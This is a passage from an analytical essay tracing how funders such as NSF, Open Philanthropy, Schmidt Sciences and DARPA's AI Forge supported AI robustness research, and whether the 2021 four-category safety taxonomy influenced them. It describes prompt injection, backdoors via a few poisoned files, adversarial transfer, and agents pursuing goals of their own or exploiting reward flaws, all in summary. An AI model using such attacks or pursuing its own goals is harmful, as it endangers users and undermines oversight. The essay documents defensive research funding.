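AI agents make this more plausible than chatbots do. A bank can write a rule that an agent never sends money to an account the customer hasn't approved, and a separate program can check each payment before it goes through. This is close to a Simplex controller taking over from an unreliable one. The rule would hold whether the agent had made a mistake, been fooled by a hidden instruction or was pursuing a goal of its own. It wouldn't stop the agent from giving the customer bad advice, since that doesn't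 involve a payment.

There is some evidence that the researchers, as well as the methods, carry over to AI safety. In her Future of Life Institute profile, Sharon Li answers a question about existential safety by describing the need for systems that recognise uncertainty and treat unknown situations with caution. She also has support from the AI safety programme at Schmidt Sciences, SafeBench's sponsor. However, she spoke at an AI safety workshop before SLES existed, so her case doesn't show that SLES moved anyone into the field.

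The awards therefore vary widely in relevance. Harvard's project and the second-round Illinois project deal directly with the kind of model that people like Hendrycks worry about, and Wisconsin's does so in part. The work on tubes and small racing cars would need several further steps before it applied to such models, the hardest of which is deciding what the system must never do.

### After the second round

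NSF has since archived the SLES call, which closes it to new proposals but doesn't cancel existing grants. The Georgia Tech and Purdue awards are scheduled to end on 30 September 2027 and the Nebraska and Augusta project on 31 July 2027, though these dates don't rule out early termination. The archived status doesn't show whether NSF replaced the programme.

Zhao and Zhang said in 2024 that they would ask NSF for further support when their grant ran out. Because the call has ended, they would now have to apply under a different one.

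The 2025 workshop suggested what such a call might include. Its organisers invited specialists in machine learning theory and language models to join the engineers, and one of the four working groups dealt only with attacks and defences. The group recommended research on prompt injection, poisoned training data and hidden triggers in robots and AI agents. It also wanted better benchmarks for agents that use outside tools, the kind of test AgentDojo provides. *Science of Safe AI* presents this as a research agenda and includes defences against attacks, which the SLES call had ruled out, in its basic definition of safety.

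## Was robustness work funded without the four categories?

Robustness research had several funders before Hendrycks and colleagues released their paper in September 2021. NSF paid for an MIT project called "Towards Adversarially Robust Machine Learning", which ran from August 2018 to July 2021, according to CPS-VO's *SaTC*. In 2019 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which develops technology for the US military, announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), a programme on defences against inputs designed to fool a model. Open Philanthropy, which later helped fund SLES, was making grants for adversarial robustness by January 2021.

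These early funders are a rough control group because they made their awards before the categories were published. If they backed much the same work as later schemes did, a robustness award from a later scheme is weak evidence that the categories changed anything. The comparison is imperfect because interest in AI grew enormously after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, which would have changed funding with or without the categories. Some early grantees also went on to write or promote the categories.

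### Open Philanthropy's grants before the paper

The table below lists nine grants for robustness research that Open Philanthropy recommended before, or probably before, the paper appeared. Three have known dates. Open Philanthropy dates its first grant for Cihang Xie's work to January 2021. Good Ventures' *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research* dates the USC grant to August 2021, and Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — Adversarial Robustness Research (Shibani Santurkar)* gives the same month for the Stanford grant.

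The other six grants appear to come from the same period. Open Philanthropy described all six as supporting robustness research "as a means to improve AI safety". Catherine Olsson investigated four of them and also worked on the Santa Cruz and Stanford grants.

| Researcher | University | Amount | Listed by |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Aleksander Madry | MIT | $1,430,000 | Good Ventures |
| Wieland Brendel | Tübingen | $590,000 | Open Philanthropy |
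| Shibani Santurkar | Stanford | $330,792 | Longterm Wiki |
| Dawn Song | UC Berkeley | $330,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| David Wagner | UC Berkeley | $330,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Zico Kolter | Carnegie Mellon | $330,000 | Good Ventures |
| Robin Jia | Southern California | $320,000 | Good Ventures |
| Matthias Hein | Tübingen | $300,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Cihang Xie | UC Santa Cruz | $265,000 | Open Philanthropy |
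| **Total** | | **$4,225,792** | |

The total is about 17 times SafeBench's prize fund and about 60 times what SafeBench awarded to AgentDojo and JailBreakV. Each grant lasted three years, long enough to support a doctoral student through much of a thesis.

The true figure is probably higher. Open Philanthropy also supported Aditi Raghunathan's research in August 2021, and later gave her group at Carnegie Mellon $343,235 to study adversarial examples. The table also omits a 2019 grant of $1,111,000 for Jacob Steinhardt's group at Berkeley, because only part of it was for robustness. Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* lists robustness first among the subjects Steinhardt's students could work on, followed by value learning and aggregating preferences.

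Eight of the nine grants in the table mention adversarial robustness, and Brendel's mentions robustness in general. Only Jia's adds "out-of-distribution generalization", which is how well a model performs on data unlike its training data. None is for unusual conditions alone. These grants were already weighted toward attacks over long tails, as the workshop later was, so the call for papers can't have caused the imbalance.

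Song, Kolter and Madry already had funding for robustness research. Song later helped to organise the NeurIPS workshop, Kolter judged SafeBench, and Hendrycks and Mazeika chose a paper by Madry and others for their sample analysis of existential risk.

Open Philanthropy reimbursed Steinhardt and three others $2,351 in technology costs for studying robustness to "unforeseen adversaries", apparently also before the 2021 paper. The sum is trivial, but Hendrycks and colleagues considered the topic neglected and called for the same kind of work in that paper.

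Steinhardt co-wrote the paper that introduced the four categories, so Open Philanthropy could have picked up some of the paper's priorities by talking to him years earlier. The early grants show that robustness research could get funded without the categories, but it is harder to tell whether it would have done as well without the people who devised them.

### How much was NSF already spending?

Open Philanthropy's grants were small next to what NSF probably spent. NSF doesn't publish a total for robustness, so *Trust Issues*, an analysis by the Federation of American Scientists, a US policy organisation, estimated one from NSF's grants. It covered the 2018 to 2022 financial years in the directorate for computer and information science (CISE), NSF's main funder of AI research. Only the last of those years began after the release of the paper that introduced the four categories, so nearly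 all the funding in the estimate was awarded without the paper's influence.

The analysts searched NSF's public database for terms such as "machine learning", "computer vision" and "RL". They kept the search broad to avoid missing AI grants, and it returned about 1,000 results a year, many of them irrelevant. They then took a random sample of 100 grants from each year, read the titles and abstracts, and sorted the grants by hand into interpretability, robustness and safety, fairness, privacy, general capabilities, or applications of existing methods. They set aside grants that weren't about AI.

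For each year, the robustness share was

$\text{share} = \dfrac{\text{money for sampled AI grants mainly about robustness}}{\text{money for all sampled AI grants}}$

Robustness received about 6% of the funding on average, with no clear trend. Interpretability and fairness each received about 2%. Privacy's share grew from almost nothing in 2018 to 5% or 6% in 2022. Together, the four subjects usually received 10% to 15%, or about 18% including grants with a secondary interest in one of them.

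The definition of robustness here is close to the 2021 paper's. It covers adversarial inputs, data that differ from the training data, and reliability in unfamiliar circumstances. It also includes projects that identify ways a system might fail. Hendrycks and colleagues would have called some of these projects monitoring.

A sample of 100 is too small to show a moderate change from one year to the next. Even if all the grants had been about AI and equal in size, a 6% share would mean six grants, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 12%. The real interval is wider, because many of the 100 weren't about AI and a single large award can shift the total. NSF could have doubled its robustness spending over the period without the analysts noticing. The five-year average is more reliable, with an interval of perhaps 4% to 8% under the same optimistic assumptions.

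The Federation of American Scientists warned readers to treat its figures cautiously, mainly because sorting the grants took so much personal judgement. Abstracts also describe what applicants promised, which may differ from what the money paid for.

Converting the percentage to dollars requires another guess, about how much of the nearly $800 million NSF spent on AI each year went through CISE. If only half did, 6% would be $24 million a year. SLES planned to spend $10 million a year, some of it on verification and monitoring. So even if the true figure was half this estimate, NSF's ordinary grants probably paid for at least as much robustness research as its dedicated safety programme did.

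The Federation of American Scientists still wanted more dedicated programmes. It thought companies had too little reason to fund much of this research, and it recommended that NSF concentrate on techniques for large models such as GPT-4. This suggests that a new programme could matter even if robustness already had plenty of money, by moving researchers from small vision models to the systems people were about to depend on.

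### The call of October 2021

Open Philanthropy had a chance to use the four categories almost immediately. About a month after the paper came out, it asked researchers to propose alignment projects on deep learning, offering up to $1 million each for as long as two years. The LessWrong page for the call, abergal (2021), in *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP*, is dated 28 October 2021. Nick Beckstead, later of the FTX Future Fund, and Asya Bergal wrote its introduction. Beckstead and Bergal set out four research directions:

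- Measuring and forecasting risks, such as models that exploit flaws in their reward or suddenly gain new abilities
- Techniques for enhancing human feedback on tasks that people find hard to judge
- Interpretability, especially working out which algorithms a network has learned
- Truthful and honest AI, meaning models that avoid falsehoods and accurately report what they believe

In the 2021 paper's categories, human feedback falls under alignment and interpretability falls under monitoring. The call's other two directions draw on both categories. None of the four directions is robustness. The closest topic in the call was models that learn a skill in training and then use it for the wrong goal in a new setting.

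The omission is surprising because Steinhardt was involved. He set out the first direction in *Measuring and forecasting risks*, with input from Beth Barnes. He argued that measuring safety would let people compare systems and hold them to a standard, which would encourage developers to invest in safety. Hendrycks later used a similar argument for benchmarks. But Steinhardt is credited on only one of the four directions, and there is no evidence that he chose the list.

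Open Philanthropy may also have settled the list too early for the paper to affect it. When it asked Alignment Forum readers to comment on a draft, it said it was unlikely to add or remove directions at that stage.

The call's own reasoning suggests a simpler explanation. Beckstead and Bergal were worried about what happens when large networks learn from poor human ratings, or learn the wrong lesson from the ratings they get. Neither problem involves an outside attacker. Open Philanthropy was also already funding adversarial robustness through separate grants.

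One issue of the ML Safety Newsletter sorted recent papers under robustness, monitoring and alignment, then announced Open Philanthropy's call under the funder's own headings, without matching the two lists.

In April 2022, Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* listed 24 recipients and a total of $14,459,002. Seven recipients were working on human feedback, seven on honesty, six on interpretability and two on measuring risks. The other two, Chelsea Finn and James Payor, were outside those groups. Another version of the list, also by Open Philanthropy, includes Surya Ganguli of Stanford and gives a total of $15,700,072.

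On either figure, Open Philanthropy spent more than three times as much through a call with no robustness heading as it had on the nine robustness grants. But it still funded robustness research outside the call. In August 2022 it recommended $200,000 for Chaowei Xiao's research on adversarial robustness at Arizona State University, according to Good Ventures' *Arizona State University — Adversarial Robustness Research*. It gave Cihang Xie's lab a further $114,000 for two graduate students. It also recommended $575,000 for Matthias Bethge's work at Tübingen and lists $730,000 for adversarial robustness at the University of Washington, though those two grants may have come before or after the call.

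An award's date also doesn't reliably show when the research happened. Xiao still had $180,707 of his $200,000 award left when he moved to Wisconsin in March 2024.

### Where robustness went after 2022

Four later programmes came from funders who could easily have known about the categories. None of them organised its work around all four.

| Programme | Main subjects | What happened to robustness |
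|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Science, 2025 | The safety properties of AI systems | Funded as a topic |
| Open Philanthropy's technical safety call, 2025 | Adversarial machine learning and four other groups | Kept, with the emphasis on attacks |
| AI Safety Fund, 2025 awards | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, agent evaluation, synthetic content | No heading, and few projects |
| AI Forge, 2026 | Interpretability, control, adversarial robustness | Kept as a heading, for attacks only |

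Schmidt Sciences, SafeBench's sponsor, runs the first of these. It chose 27 projects for a $10 million programme, an average of about $370,000 each (Adams, 2025, *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences*). Kang planned to test whether AI agents can carry out complex cyberattacks, which makes his project a dangerous-capability evaluation. Li, one of SafeBench's judges, planned a virtual environment for testing AI systems with automated red teaming, partly to find out how much access to a model each kind of test requires.

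Kolter's project is more clearly about robustness. Carnegie Mellon University's *Kolter Joins New $10M AI Safety Science Program* describes it as a study of adversarial transfer, in which an attack built for one model also works on another. If $f$ is a public model and $g$ a private one, an attacker can search for a change $\delta$ to an input $x$ that makes $f(x+\delta)$ wrong and then find that $g(x+\delta)$ is wrong too. Transfer partly makes up for many real attackers' limited access to the private model, because they may be able to practise on a public one.

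Kolter had received money from Open Philanthropy for adversarial robustness before SafeBench existed. Two philanthropic funders supported the subject several years apart, and neither needed the four categories to justify paying for it. Schmidt Sciences did have some contact with the categories' promoters, however. It sponsored SafeBench and arranged for Kang's project to get computing support from CAIS.

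Open Philanthropy's 2025 call reversed the omission of 2021. It divided 21 research areas into five groups, the first of which was adversarial machine learning, including jailbreaks, backdoors and alternatives to adversarial training. Unlike the 2021 paper, the call grouped backdoors with other attacks. In the two years before the call, members of the public had repeatedly gotten chatbots to break their safety rules, which probably explains the change better than the 2021 taxonomy does.

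The AI Safety Fund had no separate category for robustness. Its calls for proposals covered biosecurity, cybersecurity, synthetic content and the evaluation of AI agents. AI companies and philanthropies, including Schmidt Sciences, set up the fund in late 2023 with over $10 million. In December 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named eleven recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals, who shared more than $5 million.

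Judging by the titles, one of the eleven projects, "Quantifying the Safety-Adversary Gap in Large Language Models" by the research organisation FAR.AI, is about resistance to attackers. Faculty AI's project on automated red teaming for biosecurity might also count. At least four others measure AI's ability to do, or help someone do, things that might be dangerous. For example, Morgan State University planned to compare how well people carry out cybersecurity operations with and without AI tools. Dangerous-capability evaluations had also won the largest share of SafeBench's prize money.

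### AI Forge

DARPA and NSF launched AI Forge on 1 June 2026 with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). University teams can expect between $750,000 and $3 million for projects of up to a year, according to *DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge* (Griffin, 2026). DARPA's *AI Forge* reports that universities sent nearly 130 responses to the first request for information.

NSF describes 15 research challenges in interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. Three years earlier, it had excluded research on adversaries from SLES, so the four categories hardly constrained what it covered either time.

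The programme's main report, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), defines adversarial robustness as a system's ability to keep its integrity and intended performance "under deliberate attack from a thinking adversary". It then sets researchers five challenges. Three are to build models that withstand corrupted training data, systems that respond to adaptive attackers, and groups of AI agents that can cope when an attacker takes over some of them. The other two are to protect models that keep learning after deployment and to develop measurements good enough to support decisions about whether to deploy a system.

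In the first challenge, backdoors come under robustness again. DARPA notes that an attacker may need only a small, constant number of poisoned files. If the number stays constant as the training set grows, a developer can't dilute the attack by adding clean data. DARPA therefore wants models that limit how much any suspect part of the data can influence them, and tests that reveal a backdoor even when nobody can find the poisoned files. By the 2021 definitions, limiting the influence of suspect data is closer to robustness, and testing for backdoors is monitoring.

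DARPA's continual learning challenge covers both attacks and unusual conditions. Suppose a vehicle updates its model each day from what its cameras record, and the images start to change. The cause may be a new season, which the model should learn from, or an enemy slowly feeding it misleading scenes, which it shouldn't. DARPA wants methods to tell the two apart, and to make a model unlearn bad data without retraining it from scratch.

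AI Forge puts long-tail robustness work, such as tests with sudden environmental disruptions and estimates of rare but catastrophic failures, under the heading "control". An applicant with a project on a self-driving car in a hailstorm would probably apply there. The "robustness" heading remains, but it no longer covers long-tail robustness, which was half of what Hendrycks and colleagues meant by the word.

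DARPA also seems to disagree with the 2021 paper's low score for neglectedness, calling the challenges in its own report "underfunded and under-explored" because they promise companies no quick profit. The two judgements are compatible if the low score mostly reflected work on small changes to images, since DARPA instead wants to defend agents against attackers who keep probing them.

The three areas may not last long, since DARPA plans to revise its challenges every six months. By August 2026, GovSignals listed a fourth area, AI assurance, on the programme's website, and adversarial robustness was still included.

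### What does shared vocabulary prove?

Funders that use the word "robustness" often seem to have taken it from other sources rather than from one another. The Federation of American Scientists based its categories mostly on a definition of trustworthy AI from NIST, the US standards agency. DARPA credits its three areas to *America's AI Action Plan*, a White House document of July 2025, and quotes the sentence that names them.

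Even the combination of attacks and unusual conditions predates the 2021 paper. Jia's grant for "adversarial robustness and out-of-distribution generalization" came a month before it. The abstract of NSF's 2018 grant to MIT includes the question of whether machine learning will be "sufficiently reliable and resistant to malicious tampering".

Bayes' rule shows how much a shared term should count. If $I$ means that the paper influenced a programme's wording and $W$ means that the programme uses a particular phrase, then

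$\dfrac{P(I \mid W)}{P(\text{not } I \mid W)} = \dfrac{P(I)}{P(\text{not } I)} \times \dfrac{P(W \mid I)}{P(W \mid \text{not } I)}$

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that the paper influenced a funder. If 90% of funders who had followed the paper would use "adversarial robustness" as a heading, and 60% of similar funders who had never read it would too, seeing the heading should raise the estimate only to about 27%. An unusual sentence is much stronger evidence. If half of the funders who borrowed from the paper would repeat the sentence, and only one in a thousand of the others would happen to write it, seeing it should raise the same 20% estimate to more than 99%. These numbers are invented, but they show why the matching phrases in the SLES call are good evidence of borrowing and the headings of AI Forge are not.

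A small Swedish application for computing time passes the stricter test. NAISS's *Machine Learning Safety* records an allocation to Viktor Rehnberg of Chalmers University of Technology, starting in October 2023. Its abstract repeats the opening of the 2021 paper almost word for word and defines all four categories. Rehnberg writes that his project "would fit under the Monitoring part".

The project was a benchmark for mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks for unusual activity inside a network even when the input seems ordinary. This might help detect Trojans, for example. A stop sign with a sticky note on it may not look strange enough to trigger an ordinary anomaly detector, but a network with a Trojan may process it differently from any other stop sign.

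Rehnberg or a colleague had clearly read the paper or something based on it. Yet the abstract links to a public code repository for the benchmark, so work on the benchmark had probably begun before the application. The category on the form would be the same whether he chose the project because of the paper or needed a respectable introduction for a project he had already chosen.

The 2021 paper could also influence a funding call that shares none of its wording. A programme officer might read it, decide to support research on unforeseen attacks and write a call about "AI security". Better evidence than shared wording would be a draft that changed after its writers read the paper, or a researcher's account of dropping one project for another because of it. AI Forge's headings at least have a documented origin in the White House plan, a workshop in January 2026 and conversations with the plan's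 authors.
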